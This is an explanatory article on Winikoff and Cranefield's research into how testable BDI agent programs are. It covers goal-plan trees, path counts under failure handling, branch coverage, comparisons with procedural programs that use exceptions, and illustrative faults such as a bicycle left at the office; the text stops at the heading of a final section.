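# Winikoff and Cranefield on the Testability of BDI Agent Programs

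## BDI agent programs and what counts as enough testing

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that holds beliefs about its surroundings, adopts goals and pursues them by selecting plans from a library, which a programmer has usually written in advance. The model draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention and practical reasoning, and platforms for programming such agents include PRS, JACK and Jason. When one plan fails, the agent tries another. This makes BDI agents useful where things often go wrong, but it also multiplies the ways a program can behave. Anyone deploying one has to ask whether testing can give assurance that it will behave correctly.

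Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, concluded that "testing a whole BDI system is not feasible". They defined an adequate set of tests as one that covers every path through the program, and a program with only 62 actions can have about 24 trillion paths. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, used a weaker standard, branch coverage, and found that 141 tests would be enough for the same program. The two results do not conflict, because the papers define adequate testing differently.

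Michael Winikoff and Stephen Cranefield began the work at the University of Otago in New Zealand. In their November 2008 discussion paper, *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, they asked how many behaviours a BDI agent has, what drives the number, and whether testing is a feasible way to assure such systems. They kept the title for a much longer article in 2014. Winikoff, working alone, then studied branch coverage, first at a workshop and in a short conference version, *How Testable are BDI Agents?* (2016), and a year later in the journal sequel.

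### How a BDI agent carries out a goal

A plan has a pattern that names the goal it serves, a condition that must hold for the agent to use it, and a body, which is a sequence of steps. Each step is either an action, which can succeed or fail, or a sub-goal, for which the agent must find another plan. (BDI platforms treat the arrival of a goal as one kind of event, so their manuals tend to describe plans that "handle events".) Winikoff and Cranefield illustrate this with an agent that has the goal of going home and three plans for achieving it.

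| Plan | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| A, train | a train is due soon | walk to the station; check that the train is on time; catch it; walk home |
| B, bicycle | it is not raining and the agent has a bicycle | cycle home |
| C, bus | none, so the plan is always available | walk to the bus stop; check that buses are running; catch one; walk home |

When the agent acquires the goal, it first collects every plan whose pattern matches the goal, here all three. It then keeps the applicable plans, those whose conditions hold according to its current beliefs. If a train is due and it is raining, only A and C are applicable. The agent next selects one applicable plan and works through its steps in order. Platforms differ in how they select a plan, and Winikoff and Cranefield assume no particular method. If every step succeeds, the plan and the goal succeed. If a step is a sub-goal, the agent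 runs the whole cycle for it before continuing the plan.

The last part of the cycle is failure handling. Suppose the agent chose the train, walked to the station and found the trains delayed. The second step of Plan A has failed, so the plan fails and the agent never reaches the two remaining steps. Instead of giving up the goal, the agent works out again which plans are applicable, leaves out the one it has already tried, and selects from the rest. If it is still raining, only the bus is left, so the agent sets off for the bus stop. The goal fails only when no untried applicable plan remains. If that goal was a sub-goal, the plan that contains it then fails too, and the agent looks for an alternative to that plan.

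Because the agent works out the applicable plans afresh after a failure, a plan can become applicable partway through a run. In another run, no train is due and it is raining, so the agent tries the bus first, which fails because of a strike. If the rain has stopped by then, the bicycle plan is now applicable. The order in which the agent tries its plans therefore depends on the weather and the timetable as much as on the program text.

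The 2008 discussion paper also shows how Plan A might look in JACK, a commercial platform whose language extends Java. "Train due soon" becomes a comparison between the waiting time and a fixed threshold, and the plan fails if the call that checks the train returns false. The code contains no reference to bicycles or buses, so a programmer can add a fourth plan, say for a taxi, without changing the other three. Winikoff and Cranefield see this modularity as a key reason for the flexibility of BDI programs. It also makes testing harder, because the taxi plan can now come before or after any of the others, in combinations that nobody wrote down.

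These combinations matter because the agent acts as it goes. An automated planner searches for a course of action before anything happens, so it can discard a poor option without consequences. A BDI agent that drops the train plan has already walked to the station, and whatever it tries next starts from there. The go-home example could contain a fault of this kind, though Winikoff and Cranefield do not discuss it. Suppose the belief "has a bicycle" means only that the agent owns one. The bicycle plan then works if the agent tries it first, because the bicycle is at the office. But if the agent walks to the bus stop and finds the buses on strike, it will try to cycle home from there, with the bicycle still at the office. The bus plan and the bicycle plan each pass a test on their own, and the fault appears only when the agent tries the bicycle plan after the bus plan.

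Winikoff and Cranefield's results hold for the many platforms that try each applicable plan at most once until one succeeds or none is left. Jason instead raises a failure event, for which the programmer must supply a plan, although it also offers a ready-made pattern that reproduces the usual retrying. 3APL and 2APL let the programmer write rules that turn a failed plan into a different one. Winikoff and Cranefield saw no way to analyse these rules in general, because they can be almost anything.

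### The goal-plan tree

Winikoff and Cranefield redraw the program as a goal-plan tree to count its behaviours. In the example, the goal of getting home is at the top, and three branches lead down to the train, the bicycle and the bus. The branches are alternatives, so only one has to succeed. The tree stops there because every step is a plain action.

Most BDI programs have more levels than this. Suppose the programmer replaced the action "catch the train" with two sub-goals, to get a ticket and to board. The train plan would then succeed only if the agent achieved both. The ticket sub-goal might have one plan for using the machine and another for using the counter, and again only one would need to succeed. Computer scientists call this structure an and-or tree because it alternates between goals, which need any one of their plans to succeed, and plans, which need all of their sub-goals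 to be achieved.

A path is one complete course of execution through the tree, including which actions fail and which plans the agent tries next. "Walk to the station, find the train delayed, walk to the bus stop, find the buses running, catch one, walk home" is a path. If the bus breaks down and the agent cycles home instead, that is another path. Winikoff and Cranefield simplify the tree by leaving out the conditions and including only applicable plans, which the agent may try in any order. They allow any order because a plan that cannot be used at first may become available later, as in the bus-strike run, so no fixed order would cover everything that can happen. With this simplification, even the three plans for getting home give 165 paths.

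Some of these paths end with the agent at home and others with every plan exhausted. Winikoff and Cranefield call the first kind successful and the second failed, and they distinguish success from correct behaviour. In their example, a program that controls traffic signals may achieve its goal by turning every light at a junction green. The execution is successful because all its actions worked, but the behaviour is wrong. A failed execution can also be correct. If an accident has blocked the only useful bridge between two places, a program routing cars from one to the other should fail.

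To test for correctness, a tester runs the system and compares what it did with a specification of what it should do. The success or failure of the goal does not settle that comparison, so the tester cannot skip the failed paths just because the agent has already reported failure. The tester still needs to check what the agent did on the way and whether it was right to give up. Winikoff and Cranefield count the runs that somebody would have to check, but they do not model the specification or analyse the checking itself.

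### Two rules for when to stop

No finite set of tests covers every situation a program might encounter, so testers need an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, by Zhu, Hall and May, surveys the many criteria that researchers have proposed and the arguments for each. The two that matter here belong to "white box" testing, in which the tester can see the program's structure. Both refer to the control-flow graph, a diagram in which the nodes are points in the program and the arrows, or edges, show where execution can go next. Each test follows one path through this graph from start to finish.

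The all-paths criterion requires a set of tests to follow every path through the graph. Branch coverage, also called "all edges", requires the set to take every edge at least once. All-paths is the stronger criterion because any set of tests that follows every path also takes every edge.

Branch coverage and the all-paths criterion differ even for a program with just two if/else statements in a row, and Kansas State University's *Testing Branches & Paths* uses such a program to teach the difference. Call the branches of the first statement 1 and 2, and those of the second 3 and 4. Two tests satisfy branch coverage if one runs through 1 and then 4 and the other runs through 2 and then 3, because together they take all four branches. The all-paths criterion requires a test for each of the four paths (1 then 3, 1 then 4, 2 then 3, 2 then 4).

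The two missing tests can be the ones that reveal a fault. Suppose branch 1 sets a number to zero, branch 2 sets it to one, and branch 3 divides by it. The test through 1 and 4 never divides, and the test through 2 and 3 divides by one, so both pass. The program crashes only on the path through 1 and 3, which branch coverage does not require. The bicycle at the office is a fault of the same type. The gap between the criteria also grows quickly with program length. Two tests can still cover every branch of twenty such statements in a row, but there are more than a million paths through them.

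Winikoff and Cranefield point out that even all-paths testing ignores the values of variables. A set of tests can therefore satisfy the criterion and still miss faults. A program whose only statement replaces x by its square has one path, so a single test covers it, whatever the program might do with other values of x. Similarly, testing the train plan with a three-minute wait does little to show whether the threshold for an acceptable wait is badly chosen.

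Many testers would object that all-paths is too strong to be practical, usually because of loops. A program that can repeat a step any number of times has infinitely many paths, so testers set a limit on the repetitions. The goal-plan trees in the main analysis are finite and contain no loops, so their paths can be counted. Winikoff and Cranefield prefer all-paths for agents because what an agent does may depend on what it has done before, though this choice is open to dispute. In later papers, Winikoff calls all-paths conservative and branch coverage optimistic. Branch coverage is generally agreed to be the least a tester should do.

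Given an adequacy criterion, the difficulty of testing an agent program can be measured by the number of tests it needs. Winikoff and Cranefield define a program as easy to test to the extent that some adequate test set is not infeasibly large, and hard to test to the extent that every adequate set is. In 2016, Winikoff defines the measure more simply as the smallest number of tests that satisfies the criterion. Under all-paths, this is the number of paths, since each path needs its own test. Neither definition gives a threshold for "infeasible". The exact threshold hardly matters when comparing trillions of tests with 141, but whether a hundred thousand tests would be feasible depends on how fast they run and who has to judge the results.

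The measure also counts every test equally, although some agent tests take more effort to set up than others. A run in which the train arrives on time is easy to arrange. To test the path that involves a bus strike and a change in the weather, a tester has to make the buses fail and the rain stop at the right moments, even if only in a simulator.

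## How many paths a BDI program has

Winikoff and Cranefield count paths from the bottom of the goal-plan tree upwards. To keep the formulas short, they begin with a uniform tree, in which every goal has j applicable plans, every plan above the bottom layer has k sub-goals, and every branch passes through d layers of goals. Here g_d is a goal at the top of d layers, including its own, and p_d is a plan with d layers of goals beneath it. The plans for g_3 are therefore of type p_2, and a plan of type p_0 contains only actions. S(x) and F(x) are the numbers of successful and failed paths through a goal or plan x.

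### From successes alone to failure handling

If nothing fails, a goal needs only one of its plans, so its number of paths is the sum of theirs: S(g_d) = j · S(p_{d−1}). A plan needs all of its sub-goals, so their path counts multiply: S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k. With two plans per goal (j = 2) and two sub-goals per plan (k = 2), this gives 2 paths at depth 1, 8 at depth 2 and 128 at depth 3. The depth-3 figure equals 2⁷ because a run through that tree includes seven goals, each with a choice of two plans.

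The next case allows actions to fail, but the agent gives up as soon as one does. Each plan has ℓ actions before, between and after its sub-goals. If ℓ is 1 and there are two sub-goals, the plan runs action, sub-goal, action, sub-goal, action, and it can fail at any of these five steps. The second action can fail only after the first sub-goal has succeeded, which can happen in S(g) ways, so its failure accounts for S(g) paths. Adding up the five cases gives 1 + F(g) + S(g) + S(g)·F(g) + S(g)² failed paths. The depth-3 tree has 614 failed paths and still 128 successful ones, few enough that a determined team could test them all.

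Failure handling changes the count for goals, because a failed plan no longer ends the goal. The complete set of recurrences is as follows.

| Recurrence | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S(p_0) = 1 | A plan made only of actions succeeds in one way, when every action works. |
| F(p_0) = ℓ | It fails at one of its ℓ actions. |
| F(g_d) = j! · F(p_{d−1})^j | A goal fails only if all j plans fail, and the agent can try them in j! orders. |
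| S(g_d) = sum for i = 1 to j of [j!/(j−i)!] · F(p_{d−1})^(i−1) · S(p_{d−1}) | The i-th plan tried succeeds after i−1 others have failed. The factor in square brackets counts the ways to choose and order those i plans. |
| S(p_d) = S(g_d)^k | A plan still needs all k sub-goals. |
| F(p_d) = ℓ + (F(g_d) + ℓ·S(g_d)) · (S(g_d)^k − 1)/(S(g_d) − 1) | The plan fails in its opening actions, in a sub-goal, or in the actions after a sub-goal. The fraction counts the ways in which the earlier sub-goals can have succeeded. |

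The fraction in the last line is shorthand for 1 + S(g_d) + … + S(g_d)^(k−1). With k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the whole line reduces to the five cases above.

The go-home example is not uniform, but the same reasoning gives its 165 paths. The train and bus plans have four actions each, so each can fail in four ways, while the bicycle plan can fail in one. All three plans fail in 3! × 4 × 1 × 4 = 96 of the paths. The agent gets home in the other 69, of which 3 succeed at the first attempt, 18 at the second and 48 at the third. Adding a one-step taxi plan would raise the total to 790.

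For the uniform tree with j = k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the numbers are still small enough to follow by hand.

At depth 1, the goal has two plans of one action each. Four paths succeed: either plan is tried first and succeeds (2 paths), or either fails and the other then succeeds (2 more). Two paths fail, because both plans can fail in either order.

At depth 2, each plan contains two of these goals, so the plan can succeed in 4 × 4 = 16 ways and fail in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 ways. The goal above it can succeed on the first attempt in 2 × 16 = 32 ways and on the second in 2 × 31 × 16 = 992 ways, for a total of 1,024 successful paths. It can fail in 2 × 31 × 31 = 1,922 ways.

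At depth 3, each plan succeeds in 1,024² = 1,048,576 ways and fails in 3,019,651. The top goal therefore has 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths, or about 6.33 × 10¹², and about 1.82 × 10¹³ failed ones. The program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and a run without failures performs only 13 of those actions.

Winikoff and Cranefield expected the number of paths to grow with the tree's depth and breadth, but they were surprised by how much failure handling increased it. The increase arises because a single run can visit more of the tree. Without failure handling, a run tries only one plan per goal. With it, a run in which enough plans fail can work through all 62 actions, and the possible choices and failures along the way multiply the number of paths. Adding a third plan of the same shape to the top goal would multiply both depth-3 totals by about nine million.

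| j, k, d | Goals | Actions | Successful / failed, without failure handling | Successful / failed, with failure handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 21 | 62 | 128 / 614 | 6.33 × 10¹² / 1.82 × 10¹³ |
| 3, 3, 3 | 91 | 363 | 1,594,323 / 6,337,425 | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ / 2.56 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 2, 3, 4 | 259 | 776 | 1.10 × 10¹² / 6.52 × 10¹² | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ / 7.23 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 3, 4, 3 | 157 | 627 | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ / 4.18 × 10¹⁰ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ / 7.82 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

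The number of paths depends on more than the size of the tree. The tree with 157 goals has far more paths than the one with 259, partly because each of its goals has three plans instead of two. The number of paths is finite only because the agent never repeats a failed plan.

### Do results on planning already settle this?

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planners also break large tasks into smaller ones by choosing among stored recipes, and their trees look much like goal-plan trees. In the 1990s, Erol, Hendler and Nau showed that deciding whether such a planner can find any plan at all is extremely hard in the general case. Readers who know automated planning may therefore suspect that the difficulty of testing BDI agents already follows from this result.

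Winikoff and Cranefield reply that the planning results concern a different question. Take a goal with two plans, one consisting of actions a, b and c, and the other of d and e. A planner has two options to consider for achieving the goal. A BDI agent, however, may complete a and b, fail at c and then carry out d and e, or it may fail at b and switch to the second plan earlier. A tester has to treat these as different runs, and counting them as the recurrences do gives 19 paths. Planning is also trivial for the trees in this analysis, because they contain no constraints that could rule a plan out, so a suitable sequence of actions always exists.

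The reply seems right. A problem can be easy to solve and still have an enormous number of possible executions, and a complexity class would not have shown how much of the total is due to failure handling.

### More ways to fail, but a lower chance of failing

Failure handling is meant to make agents more robust, yet it raises the number of failed paths in the smallest tree from 614 to 18 trillion. The two facts are compatible because a count of paths doesn't reflect how likely each path is. Most of the new failed paths are unlikely, since they require many actions to fail.

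Without failure handling, a run of the tree with j = k = d = 3 and ℓ = 1 succeeds only if all 25 of its actions work. If each action independently fails 5% of the time, the chance of that is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the goal fails 72% of the time. With failure handling, a goal in the bottom layer fails only if three separate one-action plans all fail, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. A plan one layer up still fails about 19% of the time, nearly always because one of its own four actions fails, but the goal above it fails only if three such plans fail, which happens 0.64% of the time. The top-level goal fails 0.81% of the time. A fourth layer would raise the failure rate to 98% without failure handling, but only to 0.86% with it.

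These figures assume that the agent always has another plan to try. Winikoff and Cranefield also calculate what happens if, at each attempt, there is some chance that no remaining plan is applicable. With a 1% chance, the top goal fails 2.6% of the time, and with a 5% chance, it fails 12.8% of the time. They conclude that the effect is minor as long as such dead ends are rare compared with failed actions. This is a little generous, because when actions fail only 1% of the time, a 0.5% chance of a dead end raises the goal's failure rate from 0.006% to 0.6%, a hundredfold increase. The figures also assume that failures are independent, which favours the agent. A storm that stops the trains may well stop the buses, and then the second plan gives much less protection than calculated.

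Failed paths outnumber successful ones by about five to two in this tree, but fewer than one run in a hundred ends in failure. A tester who runs the agent many times under ordinary conditions will hardly ever see most of what it can do when things go wrong, so testing that behaviour requires making actions fail on purpose.

### Counting only runs with few failures

If most paths require an implausible number of failed actions, perhaps a tester can leave them out. Winikoff and Cranefield examine this by counting paths by length and number of failed actions. They use polynomials called generating functions, in which a successful action is written x and a failed one xy, so the exponent of x is the number of actions attempted and the exponent of y is the number that failed. They multiply the polynomials for steps in sequence and add those for alternatives. For the depth-1 goal with two one-action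 plans, the polynomial for successful paths is 2x + 2x²y, which means two paths with one action and no failure, and two with two actions and one failure. Repeating this up the tree gives the number of paths for any limit on failures.

If at most 10% of the attempted actions fail, the j = k = d = 3 tree has about 8.7 × 10⁴⁷ successful paths and 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ failed ones. With a limit of 20%, it has 6.7 × 10⁷⁷ successful paths. Most paths have a failure rate above 40%, so the limit removes nearly all of them, but far too many remain to test.

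Limiting the number of failures, instead of their rate, gives mixed results. In their 2008 discussion paper, Winikoff and Cranefield found that the smaller depth-3 tree, with 62 actions, has 1,186,693,266 paths with at most five failed actions. With at most one failed action, the same method gives 11,776 paths, all of them successful, and an automated test harness could run that many. The trillions of paths therefore matter most to someone who needs assurance about several failures in one run. It is reasonable to want that assurance for an agent whose main advantage is recovery from failure, but many testers would not demand as much.

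### Which assumptions raise or lower the count

Assuming that the agent can try its plans in any order inflates the count, because real plans have conditions that rule out many orders. If every goal in the small depth-3 tree had a fixed order for its two plans, the total would fall from 24 trillion to about 55 million. This is an extreme case, since conditions can change during a run. The model also lets every action succeed or fail regardless of what happened before. If a bus strike defeats one plan, another plan that needs the same bus an hour later will probably fail too, but the count still includes the paths where it succeeds.

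Other simplifications make the count too low. The analysis covers one agent pursuing one goal, with sub-goals pursued one at a time. If the agent pursued two sub-goals at once, the tester would also have to consider how their steps interleave. Two sequences of 13 steps can interleave in 10,400,600 ways, and three in about 8.5 × 10¹⁶. The recurrences also leave out goals that fail because no plan is applicable, and they include only one way for each action to fail. Bottom-layer plans contain just ℓ actions, with no branches. The analysis also excludes recursion, which Winikoff and Cranefield treat separately. A goal with just two plans, one a single action and the other an action followed by the same goal again, has about 3.8 × 10¹³ successful paths of at most 62 actions.

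The effect of uniformity is harder to classify, because an irregular tree can have more or fewer paths than a regular one with the same number of goals. Measuring how much this matters requires a real program.

### Checks against JACK and an industrial workflow

Winikoff and Cranefield first checked whether their model describes what a BDI platform does. They wrote two small goal-plan trees as programs in JACK, with two plans for every goal. Each action printed its name and then continued or failed, depending on an input that also determined which plan was tried first. A test harness ran the programs on all the inputs. The smaller program produced exactly the 6 paths the model predicts, and the larger one produced exactly the 162 predicted, 64 successful and 98 failed.

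This match is good evidence that the model's retrying rule is correct. JACK descends from PRS, so the result probably holds for related platforms too. But the programs were built to fit the model's assumptions, with every plan always applicable, so the match does not show that real programs fit them. No plan in either tree had more than one sub-goal, so the runs on JACK did not test the multiplication across sub-goals.

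For a real application, Winikoff and Cranefield used a Daimler prototype that Burmeister, Arnold and colleagues (2008) describe in *BDI-Agents for Agile Goal-Oriented Business Processes*. The prototype guides a proposed change to a car through description, evaluation, decision and implementation. It has 60 goals to achieve in up to seven levels, 85 plans and about 100 variables describing the situation. Winikoff and Cranefield worked from the published diagram of the goals, in which they counted 57. The upper goals divide into sub-goals, all of which the process must achieve, and alternative plans appear only at the bottom.

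The diagram does not show how many actions each plan contains, so they tried three values of ℓ for the bottom plans.

| Actions per bottom plan (ℓ) | Successful paths | Failed paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.66 × 10¹¹ | 6.27 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 6.28 × 10¹⁵ | 8.96 × 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 2.98 × 10²⁰ | 9.69 × 10²⁰ |

Without failure handling, the tree has 294,912 successful paths whatever the value of ℓ. Winikoff and Cranefield call the full totals "somewhat smaller" than those of uniform trees, which understates the difference. By number of goals, the workflow lies between the uniform trees with 21 and 91 goals, which have about 10¹² and 10¹⁰⁷ successful paths. Its count is at or near the bottom of that range, and with ℓ = 1 it has fewer paths than the tree with 21 goals. The real program still has far too many paths for all-paths testing, but the largest counts come from trees with alternatives at every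 level, a structure this program does not have.

The workflow also differs from the model in ways that the diagram does not show. Its plans can contain branches, and parts of the process can run in parallel, both of which add paths. Other features reduce the number of paths. *Goal-Oriented Autonomic Business Process Modelling and Execution*, by Greenwood and Ghizzioli, describes the software from the perspective of its maker, Whitestein Technologies. In its simplified example, the goal of assessing a change's cost has one plan for an exact calculation and another for an estimate, and the engine selects only one according to the circumstances. The counts of 10¹² and above assume that the engine tries the other plan after a failure, but neither Greenwood and Ghizzioli nor Burmeister and colleagues describe it doing so. If it does not, 294,912 is a closer estimate, before allowing for branches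 and parallel work.

The Daimler team tested the prototype with ten scenarios and found testing difficult. Winikoff and Cranefield cite this as a sign that the large number of behaviours caused trouble in practice. But the team itself, Burmeister and colleagues, attributes the complexity mainly to dependencies between plans, because a change to one variable can switch many goals and plans on or off. They also found it hard to define conditions that worked in every scenario. The path count leaves those conditions out, so it may not measure what made the prototype hard to test.

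This is also the only industrial program in the analysis, and Winikoff and Cranefield worked from its published shape, without access to the running system. They say suitable examples are hard to find because few published accounts of BDI applications give enough detail, and they concede that real systems may not have deep or heavily branching trees.

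## Branch coverage and the comparison with ordinary programs

In 2014, Winikoff and Cranefield anticipated the objection that a count of 24 trillion paths shows nothing specific to BDI agents if no sizeable program can meet the all-paths criterion. In reply, they argued that agents need a path-based standard more than other programs do, and they counted the paths through ordinary programs of the same size to see whether the totals were just as high.

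The first reply is that a plan may work as the agent's first attempt but not after another plan has failed, as with the bicycle left at the office. A tester therefore has to consider the different histories that can lead up to the plan, each of which is a path.

This is a good reason to care about paths, but it applies to ordinary code too. The division by zero in the two-conditional program also depended on what had happened earlier in the run. The difference is one of degree, and in 2016 Winikoff wrote only that agents "might be more likely" than traditional software to be affected by their history.

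### Paths through an ordinary program

For the second reply, Winikoff and Cranefield use a simple model of ordinary procedural programs, which run their statements in the order the programmer wrote them. In this model, a program is a single statement, two programs in sequence, or a conditional that selects one of two programs. Like the goal-plan trees, the model has no loops. Path counts multiply in a sequence and add in a conditional. Winikoff and Cranefield compare a BDI program with a procedural program that has as many statements as the BDI program has actions.

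The number of paths depends on how the programmer arranges the statements, so Winikoff and Cranefield look for the arrangement with the most paths, which is a sequence of small choices. Six statements arranged as three two-way choices have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, while two three-way choices have 3 × 3 = 9. A four-way choice has the same number of paths as two two-way choices, and any larger choice has fewer paths than the same statements split into smaller choices. They prove by induction that a program with m statements has at most 3^(m/3) paths when m is a multiple of 3 and at least 6. With 62 statements, two remain after twenty groups of three, so the maximum is 2 × 3²⁰, or about 7 billion.

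| Statements or actions | Most paths in a procedural program | Successful paths in the BDI program |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 6,973,568,802 | 6.33 × 10¹² |
| 363 | 5.39 × 10⁵⁷ | 1.02 × 10¹⁰⁷ |
| 776 | 2.5 × 10¹²³ | 1.82 × 10¹⁵⁷ |
| 627 | 5.23 × 10⁹⁹ | 3.13 × 10¹⁸⁴ |

The smallest BDI program has about 900 times as many successful paths as the worst procedural program of its size. For the other three BDI programs, the difference is 34 to 85 orders of magnitude.

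Running seven billion tests is also infeasible, so these maxima do not answer the objection on their own, and typical programs matter more. Winikoff and Cranefield went through all 8,448 possible programs with seven statements and found an average of 4.4 paths. Only 32 had the maximum of 12. With nine statements, the average was 5.95 and the maximum was 27. Extending the calculation to 62 statements gives an average of about 3,500 paths, which a test harness could run. The average gives equal weight to every possible arrangement, including many that nobody would write, but it suggests that all-paths testing is demanding but not absurd for short, loop-free code.

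The comparison is still uneven in one respect, because every action in the BDI model can fail, whereas a statement in the procedural model always succeeds. Winikoff later corrected this by adding exceptions.

### Counting tests for branch coverage

The 2014 article left branch coverage for future work. Branch coverage needs a different kind of calculation because one test can cover many branches. Winikoff represents each part of a BDI program as a graph with one entrance and two exits, one for success and one for failure. An arrow from the failure exit of one plan to the entrance of the next represents failure handling.

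Let t(P) be the smallest number of tests needed to cover every branch in a part P. Of these tests, y(P) leave by the success exit and n(P) leave by the failure exit. The 2016 abstract gives rules for combining the parts.

| Part of the program | Tests needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single action | 2 | One test makes it succeed and one makes it fail. |
| P followed by Q | n(P) + max(y(P), t(Q)) | Tests that fail in P stop there. Those that succeed go on and also serve as tests of Q. |
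| P with Q as a backup | y(P) + max(n(P), t(Q)) | Tests that succeed in P stop there. Those that fail go on to Q. |
| A goal with several plans | the sum, over every plan P, of y(P) + max(n(P), t(the goal without P)) | The agent can try any plan first, and the remaining plans are its backup. |

If more tests reach Q than it needs, the extra tests can leave by either exit. The full equations include terms for these extra tests, and the totals are smallest when the extra tests are divided between the exits in the most useful way.

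The simplest tree with a choice has one goal and two plans, each consisting of a single action, a or b. If the agent tries a first, one test covers the case where a succeeds. If a fails, the agent tries b, which needs two tests, one for each outcome. That makes 1 + max(1, 2) = 3 tests. Trying b first takes another three, so the goal needs six tests, of which four succeed and two fail. These are the six paths through the tree, so branch coverage needs as many tests here as covering every path.

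Branch coverage starts to need fewer tests than the all-paths criterion when one goal follows another. If two of these goals run in sequence with no other actions, the first goal fails in two tests and succeeds in four. Those four can also count towards the six tests that the second goal needs, so 2 + max(4, 6) = 8 tests are enough for branch coverage. The all-paths criterion requires every successful route through the first goal to be combined with every route through the second, which gives 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 tests. In a deep tree, this difference between taking the maximum and multiplying recurs at every level.

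| j, k, d | Actions | Tests for branch coverage, 2016 | Tests for branch coverage, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3 | 62 | 78 | 141 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 363 | 2,961 | 6,391 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 776 | 808 | 1,585 |
| 3, 4, 3 | 627 | 4,767 | 10,777 |

Winikoff considers these numbers small enough to be feasible. That is clearly true of 141, and 10,777 is realistic if software can run the tests and judge the results. The number of tests depends more on the number of plans per goal than on the size of the program. The tree with 776 actions needs a quarter as many tests as the one with 363, because its goals have two plans each instead of three. Three plans can be ordered in six ways, and the graph has separate branches for each order.

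The later figures are roughly double the earlier ones. The 2016 equations assume that a goal always has an applicable plan until the agent has tried them all. Adding one more failure branch to every goal, for the case where no remaining plan is applicable, gives exactly the four 2017 figures. A note in Winikoff's 2016 workshop paper also mentions that the analysis covers both applicable plans and "relevant" ones, which match the goal whether or not their conditions hold. The 2017 analysis therefore very probably includes the extra branch. With it, even the tree with two single-action plans needs nine tests instead of six.

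The total of 24 trillion paths for all-paths testing leaves out goals that fail because no plan is applicable, so it should be compared with the 78 tests for branch coverage. With those failures included, the comparison is between about 194 trillion paths and 141 tests.

Winikoff also reports, as an unexpected result, that disabling failure handling does not significantly reduce the number of tests needed for branch coverage. This seems to depend on the number of plans per goal. If the agent tries one plan for each goal and gives up when that plan fails, the same rules, with the extra branch, give 85, 469, 1,037 and 799 tests for the four trees. That is a reduction of 40% or less with two plans per goal, but more than 90% with three. Even the larger reduction is small compared with the effect on paths, where disabling failure handling cuts the number for the smallest tree from 24 trillion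 to 742.

### Ordinary programs with exceptions

A procedural program without exceptions never needs more tests for branch coverage than it has statements. The worst case is a program that makes a single choice among all its statements, which needs one test for each. A program with 62 statements therefore needs at most 62 tests, while the BDI program with 62 actions needs 141. The BDI program also needs more tests in the other three cases.

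Many programming languages, however, have exception handling, which resembles failure handling in BDI programs. A block of code can throw an exception when something goes wrong, and a handler then takes over. Winikoff added this construct to the procedural model in 2017. With no limit on handlers, a program with n statements can need up to 1 + (n² − n)/2 tests. For 62 statements, that is 1,892 tests, more than thirteen times the BDI figure.

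Winikoff calls the program that reaches this bound pathological, because it consists of single statements wrapped in exception handlers nested many layers deep. For a more realistic figure, he used field studies by Cabral and Marques and by Ryder and colleagues, which indicate that 0.25% to 1% of statements in object-oriented programs are exception handlers. He took 1%, rounded up, and calculated the largest number of tests such a program could need.

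| Statements or actions | BDI program | Procedural, no exceptions (at most) | Procedural, 1% handlers (at most) | Procedural, unlimited handlers (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 141 | 62 | 122 | 1,892 |
| 363 | 6,391 | 363 | 1,801 | 65,704 |
| 776 | 1,585 | 776 | 6,940 | 300,701 |
| 627 | 10,777 | 627 | 4,362 | 196,252 |

For 62 statements, 1% rounds up to one handler, which almost doubles the maximum, to 122 tests. A program can reach this maximum by choosing among 61 statements, each of which either finishes normally or throws an exception to a handler made of the one remaining statement. All of Winikoff's figures for procedural programs fit the formula (h + 1)(n − h) + h(h − 1)/2, where n is the number of statements and h is the number of handlers. When a program has few handlers, each new one adds nearly as many tests to the maximum as the program has statements.

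The BDI program needs more tests than its procedural counterpart in three of the four cases. The exception is the tree with 776 actions, where the procedural program has eight handlers and can need more than four times as many tests as the BDI program. Lowering the share of handlers to 0.25% would not reverse this result, since a program with two handlers among 776 statements can still need up to 2,323 tests.

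The score of three to one is also fragile. The smallest BDI program needs only slightly more tests than its procedural counterpart, 141 against 122, and with the 2016 figure of 78 it would need fewer, leaving two cases on each side. However, the procedural figures are maxima, and most procedural programs of the same size would need fewer tests. The results suggest that BDI programs are clearly harder to cover when each goal has three plans, but with two plans the result depends on details of the model.

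Exceptions make no such difference under the all-paths criterion. Winikoff found that BDI programs still have more paths than procedural programs of equal size, even when pathological procedural programs are allowed. A realistic number of exception handlers barely changes the number of paths in a procedural program. Including exceptions removes the unevenness in the 2014 comparison, where only the BDI programs could fail and recover.

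### A fault that branch coverage can miss

Branch coverage can expose some faults that depend on what the agent did earlier. In Winikoff's graph, the bicycle plan from the go-home example appears several times, as a first choice and again after the bus, the train or both have failed. The tests must take the branches of each appearance. The 2016 rules give 37 tests for this program, compared with 165 for all paths. Any such set of 37 must include a run in which the agent walks to the bus stop, gives up on the bus and later tries to cycle, so the tests would expose the fault with the bicycle left at the office.

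Once a goal succeeds, though, the graph no longer shows how the agent achieved it. All successful routes through one sub-goal lead to the same entry point of the next, but a fault can depend on which route the agent took.

Suppose an agent must buy a ticket and then enter the platform. It can buy the ticket from a machine or at a counter, and it can enter through an ordinary gate or an express gate that charges a supplement. In one run, the machine takes the fare and then jams. The agent pays again at the counter, so the ticket sub-goal succeeds, but its travel account is now almost empty. If the agent then uses the express gate, it achieves every goal but wrongly overdraws the account, because the programmer forgot to make the express-gate plan check the balance.

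This program has the same structure as the two goals in sequence, so it needs eight tests for branch coverage. Those tests must include a run in which the machine fails and the counter succeeds, and runs through the express gate, but they need not include a run that does both. Of the 1,560 sets of eight tests that satisfy branch coverage, 840 miss the fault. Testing all 26 paths would always include the combination that exposes it.

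## What else can give assurance about autonomous agents

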